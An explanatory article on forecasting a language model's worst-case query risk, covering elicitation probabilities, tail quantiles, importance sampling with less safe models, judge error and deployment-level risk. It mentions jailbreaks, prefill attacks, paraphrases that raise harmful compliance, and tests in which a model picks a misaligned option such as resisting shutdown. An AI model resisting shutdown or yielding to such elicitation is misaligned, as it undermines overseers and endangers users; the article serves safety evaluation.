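# Forecasting a language model's worst-case query risk from tail quantiles

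## Why a small test misses the riskiest queries

Forecasting worst-case query risk means estimating, before a company releases a language model, how likely the model is to misbehave on the most dangerous query it will receive in use. A model's replies are partly random. Most queries almost never lead to a harmful reply, but a few often do. A developer can measure this risk for perhaps a thousand queries. The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest of these to the far larger number that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Later papers have analysed its errors, and one has trained models to make its forecasts more accurate.

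Forecasts are needed because models receive far more queries in deployment than in testing. Safety evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries. OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT users sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, when it had a little over half a billion users. It now has more than 1 billion (OpenAI, *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*), so the daily figure has probably grown. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a test of 1,000 queries equals about a thirtieth of a second of traffic.

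Much larger tests have the same problem. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to give a forbidden answer to only one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of including none of these prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

A test can also miss failures because its queries differ in kind from the ones users send. Jones and colleagues set this separate problem aside by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when that assumption holds, a small test has far fewer queries than deployment, so it can still miss the riskiest ones.

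### What a test with no failures rules out

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 independent queries to a model, samples one output for each, and finds none harmful. If each output is harmful with probability $q$, the chance of this result is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.003. So at 95% confidence the tester can exclude failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000, but not lower ones.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that after $n$ operations without a given complication, the 95% upper limit on its probability is $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30. After 300 such operations, a surgeon can tell the next patient that the risk is probably below 1%. For a language model that passes 1,000 test queries without a failure, the limit is 3 in 1,000. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day,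 that rate would mean 7.5 million failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 7.5 billion trials without a failure, or three days of traffic. These figures assume the test queries were drawn at random from all messages. If the tester used only harmful requests, the limit applies only to the harmful requests among those messages.

The expected number of failures is the query volume times the average failure probability, a product that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses to turn test results into expected incidents. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude or more on this measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work through a small case: a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance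 of a harmful output, produce on average one harmful output a day. (Their footnote also treats 1 as the approximate chance of at least one harmful output. That chance is really about 63%, because some days bring none and others bring two or more.)

### Two sources of chance

So far, "failure rate" has combined the randomness in which query arrives with the randomness in which output the model samples in reply. The forecasting method depends on keeping the two separate.

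Fix a query $x$ and let the model answer it over and over. Some fraction of the outputs will show the behaviour in question, for instance usable instructions for making chlorine gas. In the limit, that fraction is the query's *elicitation probability*:

$$p(x) = \mathbf{P}_{o \sim \text{model}(x)}[B(o) = 1]$$

Here $o$ is an output that the model samples for $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Angell and colleagues call $p(x)$ the query risk. Once the model, its sampling settings and the definition of the behaviour are set, $p(x)$ is a fixed number for each query $x$, so it varies only with the choice of $x$.

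A test with one output per query cannot distinguish a small risk on every query from a large risk on a few. Suppose model A gives a harmful output with probability 1 in 1,000 on every query, while model B always gives one on 1 query in 1,000 and never on the rest. If the tester draws a fresh query for each trial, the chance of a harmful output is 1 in 1,000 per trial for both models, so no number of trials will tell them apart. Yet the largest elicitation probability is 0.001 for A and 1 for B. Someone who wants a harmful output from A has to ask about a thousand times, but someone who finds the right query for B can use it every time and share it with others. B's developer can also look for the harmful queries and patch them, which would not work for A because every query carries the same risk.

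Real models show much of A's pattern. Angell and colleagues note that most safety tests vary the inputs but take only one or a few outputs for each. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five safety-trained models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). When they took a single output, choosing the most likely next piece of text at every step, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 answered 1.0%, so the two looked about equally safe. After 10,000 random samples per request, Qwen2.5-7B had given at least one harmful output to 63.9% of the requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%. Many queries that passed the single-output test therefore had small but nonzero elicitation probabilities, and Qwen2.5-7B had far more of them than Phi-4.

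*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also found non-zero failure rates on fixed prompts, including a rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. The paper concludes that single-sample tests systematically underestimate risk, but this does not apply to the *average* risk over queries, which one randomly sampled output per query estimates without bias. More outputs only make that estimate less noisy. A single output cannot show whether a particular query that passed would fail on the fiftieth attempt or the ten-thousandth. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, explains that a jailbreaking technique may fail in thousands of attempts during evaluation and then succeed somewhere in a million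 attempts after release.

### Why a probability carries more information than a pass

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 test queries once, and neither fails. Their pass/fail records are identical. Now suppose the tester also measures the elicitation probability of each query. The first model's highest is one in a billion. The second model's three highest are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and all 1,000 add up to 0.05. The second model had about a 95% chance of a clean record, even though one of the queries gets a harmful answer one time in fifty. If the risk keeps climbing in the same way, a larger set of queries will include worse ones.

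This is why the method uses a continuous risk. The elicitation probability measures how close a query came to producing a failure, even when no output in the test was harmful. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about any score that measures a system's distance from failure, and apply it to language models and to software agents that move through a simulated world. Jones and colleagues consider a developer who has 100 failed jailbreaks and wants to know whether any of 10,000 or 100,000 more from the same source would succeed. The pass/fail record gives the developer only the $3/n$ limit, while the 100 probabilities also show how quickly risk grows from the ordinary failed jailbreak to the one that nearly worked.

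Model B shows the limit of this extra information. A test of 1,000 queries will contain none of B's bad queries about 37% of the time. When that happens, the tester measures 1,000 elicitation probabilities of exactly zero, and no calculation on those zeros can reveal the query that always fails. Measuring probabilities helps when risk rises gradually from common queries to rare ones, but not when the dangerous queries are of a kind missing from the test.

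### Quantiles of the risk distribution

Each query that users might send has an elicitation probability, and together these probabilities form a distribution of risk across queries. There is good reason to expect this distribution to be lopsided. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that dangerous errors on RadSaFE-200, a benchmark of clinical questions, were concentrated in a small subset of the questions. All 34 models in the study got the worst question wrong, and 33 of them made an error classed as high-risk. On several questions, the high-risk error rate averaged above 60% across six ways of running the models. These rates count errors across models and set-ups, so they are not elicitation probabilities for any one model, but they show the same sort of unevenness. An average over such a benchmark describes the typical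 question and hides the few where most of the danger lies.

Two functions describe the upper end of the distribution. The *survival function* $S(t)$ is the fraction of queries whose risk lies above a value $t$. It starts near 1 for tiny values of $t$ and falls towards 0 as $t$ rises. The *tail quantile* $Q(n)$ runs the other way, from a rarity to a risk. It is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds:

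$$\mathbf{P}_{x}[\,p(x) \ge Q(n)\,] = \frac{1}{n}$$

$Q(100)$ is therefore the 99th percentile of the risk distribution, and $Q(10{,}000)$ is the 99.99th.

The formula also shows why these percentiles represent the worst query in a batch. If we draw $n$ queries at random, each has a $1/n$ chance of reaching $Q(n)$, so on average $n \times 1/n = 1$ of them does. Among 100 queries, about one reaches the 99th percentile, so the worst of the 100 should have a risk near it. Among 10,000 queries, about one reaches the 99.99th percentile. The actual maximum varies by chance above or below $Q(n)$ from batch to batch, but $Q(n)$ is fixed for a given model and query distribution, so it is a sensible quantity to forecast.

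Now take an *evaluation set* (the queries whose risks the developer measures before release) of size $m = 1{,}000$. The 99th percentile is easy to estimate from it, because about ten of the 1,000 queries lie at or beyond that level. The 99.99th percentile is another matter. The expected number of queries at or beyond it is $1{,}000/10{,}000 = 0.1$, and about nine times out of ten the set contains none at all. The same arithmetic gives the following for a test of 1,000 queries:

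| Quantile | Percentile | Expected number of test queries at or above it | Chance that the test contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q(100)$ | 99th | 10 | over 99.99% |
| $Q(1{,}000)$ | 99.9th | 1 | 63% |
| $Q(10{,}000)$ | 99.99th | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ | 99.9999th | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| $Q(1{,}000{,}000{,}000)$ | 99.9999999th | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

Even if a one-in-10,000 query happens to land in a test of 1,000, the tester can't tell from the sample that it is that rare. The tester sees only that it has the highest risk of the 1,000, and would naturally take it for a one-in-1,000 query. A test of 1,000 can rank risks only down to a rarity of about one in 1,000, so any figure for $Q(10{,}000)$ has to come from an assumption about how the distribution continues beyond the highest risk observed.

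The *extrapolation ratio*, $n/m$, measures the distance past that point, where $n$ is the size of the *deployment set*, the queries whose risk the developer wants to forecast. With 1,000 test queries, the ratio is 10 for a deployment set of 10,000 queries and 2.5 million for one day of ChatGPT messages at the 2025 rate.

### A method from flood defence

Engineers who build sea walls have long faced this problem. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, a Dutch government committee recommended in 1960 that the defences of the most exposed region withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given year. The sea-level records then covered only about 70 years, so statisticians estimated this level by extending the pattern of the highest levels on record.

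*Comparison of tail models and data for extreme value analysis* (de Valk and van den Brink, 2023) explains that Dutch safety assessments for some places now need estimates of wind speeds and sea levels with return periods of up to several million years, based on reliable records of between 70 and 140 years. The longest of these periods are tens of thousands of times the length of the records, so the Dutch institutes responsible have turned to large sets of simulated weather to supplement the measurements.

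Such estimates rely on extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in random samples. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the suitably rescaled maximum of a large sample follows one of only three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. A statistician who knows which type applies can use the high values in a record to draw inferences about higher values that nobody has yet seen.

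Schwarzer and Niekum trace one use of extreme value theory in machine learning to 2018, when researchers used it to estimate how well neural networks withstand deliberately altered inputs. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues extended it to the elicitation probabilities of a language model's queries. Their team came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Mila institute in Quebec, and the University of California, Berkeley. Each query corresponds to a year in the flood problem, and its elicitation probability corresponds to the water level. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold the water is further down.

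In an example from Jones and colleagues, a developer measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 queries and calculates how it grows from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The developer then extends that growth, as a straight line on a suitable scale, to the top 0.001%, the level expected of the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

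## Measuring the risk of a single query

The forecast starts from an elicitation probability for each query in the evaluation set. A tester can estimate this probability from sampled replies or replace it with something easier to compute. Some methods need far more compute than others, and those that need the least measure something other than the risk the developer cares about.

Jones and colleagues tested whether models would give out dangerous information. They picked 19 chemical and biological substances and, for each, a fact that the model should withhold. A language model trained to help with any request then wrote 100,000 queries per substance to try to get that fact from the model under test. The team discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. That left up to 1.9 million queries to measure on each of four models.

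### Reading the probability off the model

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens. Before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability that it replies to query $x$ with one exact text $o$, made of $T$ tokens, is therefore a product:

$$P(o \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid x, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

If the tester writes the harmful reply in advance, a single run of the model over the query and reply (a *forward pass*) gives the probability of each token in the reply given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply. Jones and colleagues wrote one short sentence as the reply for each substance and used its probability as the query's elicitation probability. This measure has no sampling noise, and computing a risk of one in a trillion takes no more computation than computing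 a risk of one half.

The probability that a model replies with one exact sentence understates the risk of a query, because the model can give away the same fact in many ways. A reply that names the same two ingredients in the opposite order is a different sentence, so the measure doesn't count it. The size of the error varies between queries. A query that asks for a long report might make the model quite likely to reveal the fact somewhere, yet very unlikely to reply with that exact sentence. The values are also tiny. If the sentence has twelve tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.3, the whole sentence has a probability of about one in two million.

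Jones and colleagues' second measure uses only the factor for the word that carries the fact, which is 0.3 in this example. It comes from the same forward pass, but it is the probability of that word *given* that the reply already contains the start of the sentence. A model that refuses usually does so in its first few words, which this measure leaves out. The measure therefore fits an attacker who can "prefill" the reply, meaning write its opening and have the model continue, but it can greatly overstate the risk from anyone else.

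For some behaviours, a forward pass gives the exact elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues also asked a model multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The behaviour is choosing that option, so the elicitation probability is the probability the model assigns to it, although the model may act differently in an open-ended task. Schwarzer and Niekum used the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word, which also doesn't require generating full replies.

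### Sampling replies and counting

The direct approach is to sample $k$ replies to the query, count the harmful ones, $h$, and estimate the risk as $h/k$. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained the substance's keyword. Keyword scoring takes little compute, but it flags refusals that mention the word and misses correct answers that avoid it.

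Measuring the risk of a rare behaviour by sampling takes many replies. For a small risk $p$, the typical error of $h/k$ relative to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{pk}$, where $pk$ is the expected number of harmful replies. To get within about 10%, the tester needs around 100 harmful replies. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million replies to one query.

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) sampled 10,000 replies from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests. A small language model trained for the purpose graded each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of 0.75 or more as harmful. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered five requests (1.6%) harmfully. With 10,000 replies per request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% (one request) to 17.9%.

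These percentages depend on the number of samples. A request with a risk of about 1 in 14,000 has an even chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 10,000, so the 74.0% is roughly the share of Llama's requests with risks above that level. This figure is one point on the survival function, and a request that fails once in 10,000 attempts counts the same as one that fails half the time. Part of the jump comes from the switch to random sampling, because a request with a 40% chance of a harmful reply under random sampling can pass the single-reply test every time.

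### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a less safe version of the model, which produces harmful replies often, and then correcting for the difference. Let $P(o \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $o$, and $R(o \mid x)$ the probability that the less safe version does. As before, $B(o)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $R$ leaves the elicitation probability unchanged:

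$$p(x) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x)\,B(o) = \sum_{o} R(o \mid x)\,\frac{P(o \mid x)}{R(o \mid x)}\,B(o)$$

The right-hand side is an average over replies from the less safe version. The tester can therefore sample $o_1, \ldots, o_k$ from that version and compute

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(o_i \mid x)}{R(o_i \mid x)}\,B(o_i)$$

Each harmful reply counts in proportion to how likely the original model is to give it. The estimate is correct on average if the less safe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

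Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 1 time in 10,000, the less safe version does so half the time, and every harmful reply is 5,000 times more likely from the less safe version. Out of 500 replies from the less safe version, about 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weights sum to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

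Ordinary sampling would need about five million replies to match the precision of those 500, but the reduction is far smaller in practice because real weights vary. Each weight is a product over all the tokens in a reply, so small differences between the two models compound, and a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the sum. Making the substitute model less safe yields more harmful replies but also takes it further from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the substitute on a tenth of the requests to keep the estimates stable. They report matching the 10,000-sample results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 are enough for risks of around 1 in 10,000. They also tested two models for flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each trait. The method worked there too, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

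The comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it covers only risks that such a sample could detect. One request in the paper has an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, and no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm that. Even the reference values are rough. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 suggest a risk of 0.001, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself and must be a slip.)

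Cheaper estimates let Angell and colleagues test how far a query's risk depends on its wording. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a subset of 100 requests they took the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 new replies to it. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 61% of these paraphrases, against 11% of the original requests. An elicitation probability thus belongs to an exact string of text, and a tester who measures one phrasing of a question has learned little about the others. (They went on to use their estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen queries.)

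Importance sampling requires the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside auditor often lacks. It also produces many harmful outputs. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This concern seems more serious for software agents that can act than for text that nobody reads. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) find rare replies without a substitute model. They repeatedly edit a reply to a fixed prompt and accept or reject each edit, but they tested this method on the readability of children's stories.

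### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri claim a larger saving in a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled reply). They also use a less safe variant, but they blend it with the original model. At each step, both models score the possible next tokens. The method mixes their scores, with weight $\alpha$ on the original, and samples the next token from the result. The mixture is the less safe variant at $\alpha = 0$ and the original at $\alpha = 1$.

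As $\alpha$ rises, the blended model complies with a harmful request less often. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%. They measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is still common enough to measure, fit a line, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$. If 10% of replies comply at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, the line predicts 0.01% for the original model. They change $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05, using 10 replies per step to find where to begin the fit and 13 to 100 per step for the fit itself.

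The researchers tested one model, Qwen 3 4B, on 200 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the prompts the model had never complied with in 100 replies, and divided them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 replies and those it never did. They scored each method on how well it told the two groups apart, measured as the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. The blending method matched ordinary sampling on this score with up to 30 times fewer replies.

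That test measures only ranking, so a method that overestimated every risk a hundredfold would get the same score. The result therefore does not support the post's claim to recover the compliance rate itself. This matters for a tail forecast, which depends on how far apart the highest risks are as well as on their order. For the same reason, the 30 can't be compared with the 10 to 20 of Angell and colleagues, who measured errors in the probabilities. The post reports beating importance sampling, but its version samples the less safe variant directly and describes none of the tuning that Angell and colleagues rely on. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the method needs a second model in which the behaviour is common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. A developer who used these estimates in a tail forecast would be extrapolating twice, from the blended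 models to the original and then from the test queries to rarer ones.

### How noise inflates the highest risks

Sampling error distorts a tail forecast more than an average. Overestimates and underestimates of individual queries' risks offset each other in an average, but a tail forecast uses the highest measured risks, which are more likely to be overestimates.

Suppose that 10,000 queries all have a true risk of exactly 0.001 and the tester samples 100 replies to each. The expected results are:

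| Harmful replies out of 100 | Measured risk | Expected number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,048 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 906 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.04 or more | 0.04 |

One or two queries will probably show a risk of 0.03, which is 30 times the true risk of 0.001. Every query has the same true risk, so the distribution has no tail, yet the measured risks climb from 0.01 to 0.02 to 0.03, with fewer queries at each level. A line fitted through the highest measured risks would predict still higher risks in a larger deployment.

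Checking the forecast against a larger sample of queries would not reveal the error if the tester measured that sample in the same way. Jones and colleagues compared forecasts based on sampled risks with maximum risks that were also estimated by sampling, so both could be inflated. In the example, the forecast and the measured maximum might agree on 0.03 when the true maximum is 0.001. The problem is smaller when the top queries have high true risk. At a true risk of 0.3, the value measured from 100 replies is typically within about 0.05 of the truth. The problem does not arise for risks read directly from the model's probabilities, which is one advantage of the two cruder measures.

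One remedy is to fit a distribution to the counts rather than the fractions. To predict how an attacker's success grows with repeated attempts, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the distribution of risk across queries in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They note that treating $h/k$ as noise-free can distort this distribution when $k$ is small. Instead, they assume that the true risks follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and choose the curve that makes the observed counts most likely. Applied to the table above, this method would show that a single shared risk of 0.001 explains all the counts. It also handles queries with unequal numbers of replies.

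In simulations with 159 queries, Feng and colleagues recovered the distribution of risks almost as well from 50 attempts per query as from 1,000. But they drew the simulated risks from a beta distribution, which is also what the method assumes. With real queries, the many ordinary ones largely determine the fitted curve, so its shape among the riskiest few comes mostly from that assumption.

### Zeros, and where to spend the samples

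With 100 replies per query, the smallest risk above zero that a tester can record is 0.01. Every query with no harmful reply is recorded as zero, whether its true risk is one in a billion or one in 200. A query with a risk of one in 200 has about a 61% chance of producing no harmful reply in 100. The forecast uses the logarithm of the risk, and zero has no logarithm, so these queries cannot be included in the fit. The zeros could be replaced with a small number, but that number would be arbitrary and the fitted line would depend on it. Parulekar and Liu (2026) had a similar problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* when they compared ways of estimating how often random inputs trigger a given output, because error measures based on logarithms are undefined for a method that returns zero.

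Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest risks, so they need at least ten queries with a measured risk above zero. For substances with fewer than ten after 100 replies per query, they raised the number of replies to 500. That requires five times as many replies and lowers the smallest nonzero risk they can measure only to 0.002.

They suggest, but did not try, a method that needs fewer replies. Since only the highest risks enter the fit, the tester can stop sampling queries that are unlikely to be among them. In the example of 10,000 identical queries, a first round of 100 replies per query takes a million replies. The tester could then sample 10,000 new replies to each of the 100 highest-scoring queries, which takes another million. Measuring every query that precisely would take 100 million. After the second round, most of the 100 estimates would be close to the true risk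 of 0.001 and the highest would be a little under 0.002, so the highest estimate would be about twice the true risk instead of thirty times.

The second round has to use only new replies. The tester selected these queries partly for first-round counts that were high by chance, so including those counts would restore some of the bias. A short first round also discards some queries that belong at the top, such as most of those with a risk of one in 200 that happened to produce no failures. A short first round works best when the riskiest queries are much riskier than the rest.

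### When the judge is wrong

All the sampling methods need something to decide whether a reply is harmful, and with millions of replies that is usually a keyword or another language model. Suppose the judge catches a fraction $r$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless ones. The measured risk then tends towards

$$p_{\text{measured}} = r\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

When $p$ is small, the second term can be much larger than the first. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) works through this for Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of the images and videos that users see. If 0.1% of the content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags breaks no rule. For a query with a true risk of one in a million, a judge with the same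 false-positive rate would give an estimate of about one in a thousand. Sampling more replies would not help, because the estimate would converge on the wrong value.

Importance sampling has the same bias, but it is harder to notice. In the earlier example, each truly harmful reply had a weight of 1/5,000. A refusal is half as likely under the less safe version as under the original, so its weight is about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 500 replies, the mistake adds 0.004 to an estimate that should be 0.0001. With $f$ at 0.1%, this would happen to roughly one query in five, and those queries would rank at the top of the list.

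If the tester knows $r$ and $f$, the formula can be solved for the true risk:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{measured}} - f}{r - f}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this correction for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with $r$ and $f$ estimated from replies that people have labelled. The correction is nearly useless for very small risks, because it subtracts $f$, and the result is meaningful only if the error in $f$ is smaller than $p$. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within one in a million, people would have to label about a billion harmless replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites epidemiological work in which the corrected figure could have a larger average squared error than the raw one. The correction also gets noisier as the judge gets worse.

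Missed harms distort a non-zero measurement less. A judge that catches one harmful reply in five makes the risk look five times too small, which is minor compared with a thousandfold error. However, *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a judge that missed most of the failure patterns in agents handling transactions, points out that a judged failure rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have labelled some of the outputs. The $3/n$ rule still applies, but only to failures that the judge would recognise.

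Real judges do not err at the same rate on every query. If most false alarms come from a few queries with confusing wording, those queries will look like the most dangerous in the set. The tail forecast uses so few queries that correcting these errors by hand is practical. People can read the flagged replies to the top ten, throw out the mistakes, and repeat the check on whichever queries move up to replace them. This review will miss a dangerous query if the judge has passed its harmful replies as safe, because nothing flags that query for review.

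## From a tail quantile to a statement about deployment

Once the developer has measured the risks in the evaluation set, a straight line through the highest of them, on a suitable scale, gives a forecast of $Q(n)$ for any number of queries $n$. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a more concrete quantity, such as the chance of a harmful output in the first 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues compute three such quantities, which can give very different impressions of the same model.

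All three start from the line that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest risks, $\log S = a\psi + b$. Here $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ is a query's elicitation score, $S$ is the fraction of queries that score higher, and the logarithms are natural. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving for $p$ gives the forecast of $Q(n)$. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries puts $Q(100)$ at one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ at one in 10,000. The line through these points has $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$. The surprisal, $-\log p$, then falls by a third whenever $n$ grows tenfold. It is 13.8 at $n = 100$, 9.2 at $n = 1{,}000$, 6.1 at $n = 10{,}000$ and 4.1 at $n = 100{,}000$, where the risk is about 0.017.

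### Worst-query risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ deployment queries:

$$\max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i)$$

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-case risk among $n$ queries as $Q(n)$, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.017. The actual maximum varies around this value from one batch of queries to another.

To see how far apart the two can be, let $F(t) = 1 - S(t)$ be the chance that a single random query has a risk of at most $t$. The worst of $n$ queries is at most $t$ only if every one of them is. For independent queries that has probability $F(t)^n$, so

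$$\mathbf{P}\left[\max_{1 \le i \le n} p(x_i) > t\right] = 1 - F(t)^n$$

If $t = Q(n)$, each query stays below $t$ with probability $1 - 1/n$, and all $n$ do so with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, about 37% for large $n$. The worst query therefore exceeds $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues write that an unbiased method should underestimate the worst query half the time. That is right for a forecast of the median maximum, but a perfect forecast of $Q(n)$ would underestimate the worst query about 63% of the time.

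The same formula gives the median. The chance that all $n$ queries stay below $Q(N)$ is about $e^{-n/N}$, which equals one half when $N = n/\log 2$, or about $1.44n$. Other percentiles follow in the same way:

| Chance that the worst query exceeds this level | Level | Risk in the example, $n = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $Q(0.33n)$ | 0.007 |
| 63% | $Q(n)$ | 0.017 |
| 50% | $Q(1.44n)$ | 0.022 |
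| 5% | $Q(19.5n)$ | 0.088 |

Even if the developer knew the tail exactly, the 90% range for the worst query would run from 0.007 to 0.088, a factor of nearly 13. A larger evaluation set would not narrow this range. In practice, the developer's estimate of the tail is also uncertain, especially at the upper end, which depends on the risk of one query in about two million.

Angell and colleagues use the formula without a fitted line. They estimate $F(t)$ as the fraction of evaluation queries with a risk of at most $t$, which works for thresholds that some evaluation queries exceed. When $t$ is above the highest measured risk, the estimated $F(t)$ is 1, so the formula gives a zero chance of a query with a risk above $t$, however large the deployment.

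### Behaviour frequency

The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. This is the survival function at $\tau$, so the developer uses the line in the other direction, from a risk to a rarity:

$$\mathbf{P}_x[p(x) > \tau] = \frac{1}{n'}, \quad \text{where } Q(n') = \tau$$

For a threshold of 0.5, the elicitation score is $-\log(-\log 0.5) \approx 0.37$. The line gives $\log S \approx -5.68 \times 0.37 - 19.5 = -21.6$, or about one query in 2.4 billion. For a threshold of 0.1, it gives one in 2.6 million. The formula for the maximum then gives 100,000 queries about a 4% chance of including one with a risk above 0.1, and about a 1 in 24,000 chance of including one above 0.5.

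The choice of threshold determines how far the developer has to extend the line. A threshold of 0.1 requires extending it to 2,600 times the 1,000 test queries, and a threshold of 0.5 requires 2.4 million times. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only for extensions of up to about a thousandfold. Where the risk rises slowly, the frequency is also sensitive to small errors in the line. In the example, $Q(n)$ is 0.45 at one billion queries and 0.5 at 2.4 billion, so an error of 0.05 in the risk changes the frequency by a factor of 2.4.

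Thresholds are often arbitrary, but some follow from how the model is used. In their multiple-choice tests of misaligned actions, Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. With two options per question, a model that always picks the likelier one takes the misaligned action exactly when that action's probability exceeds 0.5. The behaviour frequency at that threshold is then the fraction of system prompts under which the model would choose the misaligned action.

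### Aggregate risk

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

It depends on all the queries, including many that the line does not describe, so Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation. For each of the $n$ queries, they draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and assign the risk at that quantile. If $u$ is below $1 - 1/m$, where $m$ is the size of the evaluation set, they use the quantile of the measured risks. Otherwise they use the forecast, $Q(1/(1-u))$. With 1,000 test queries, $u = 0.62$ gives the 62nd percentile of the measured risks, and $u = 0.9999$ gives $Q(10{,}000)$, which is 0.0022 in the example. They then put the $n$ simulated risks into the formula.

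There is a shortcut for the average over many simulated batches. Because the queries are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the average aggregate risk is $1 - (1 - \mu)^n$, where $\mu$ is the mean elicitation probability. If the whole distribution in the example follows the line, $\mu$ is about 1.3 in a million, which gives:

| Deployment queries | $Q(n)$ | Average aggregate risk |
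|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 74% |

With a million queries, at least one harmful output is more likely than not, although the worst query would probably have less than a one-in-ten chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

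In the example, a developer could not reliably estimate the mean from the test without a forecast. About 92% of the mean comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. A test of 1,000 queries contains about one of these, so the measured average would depend heavily on which one.

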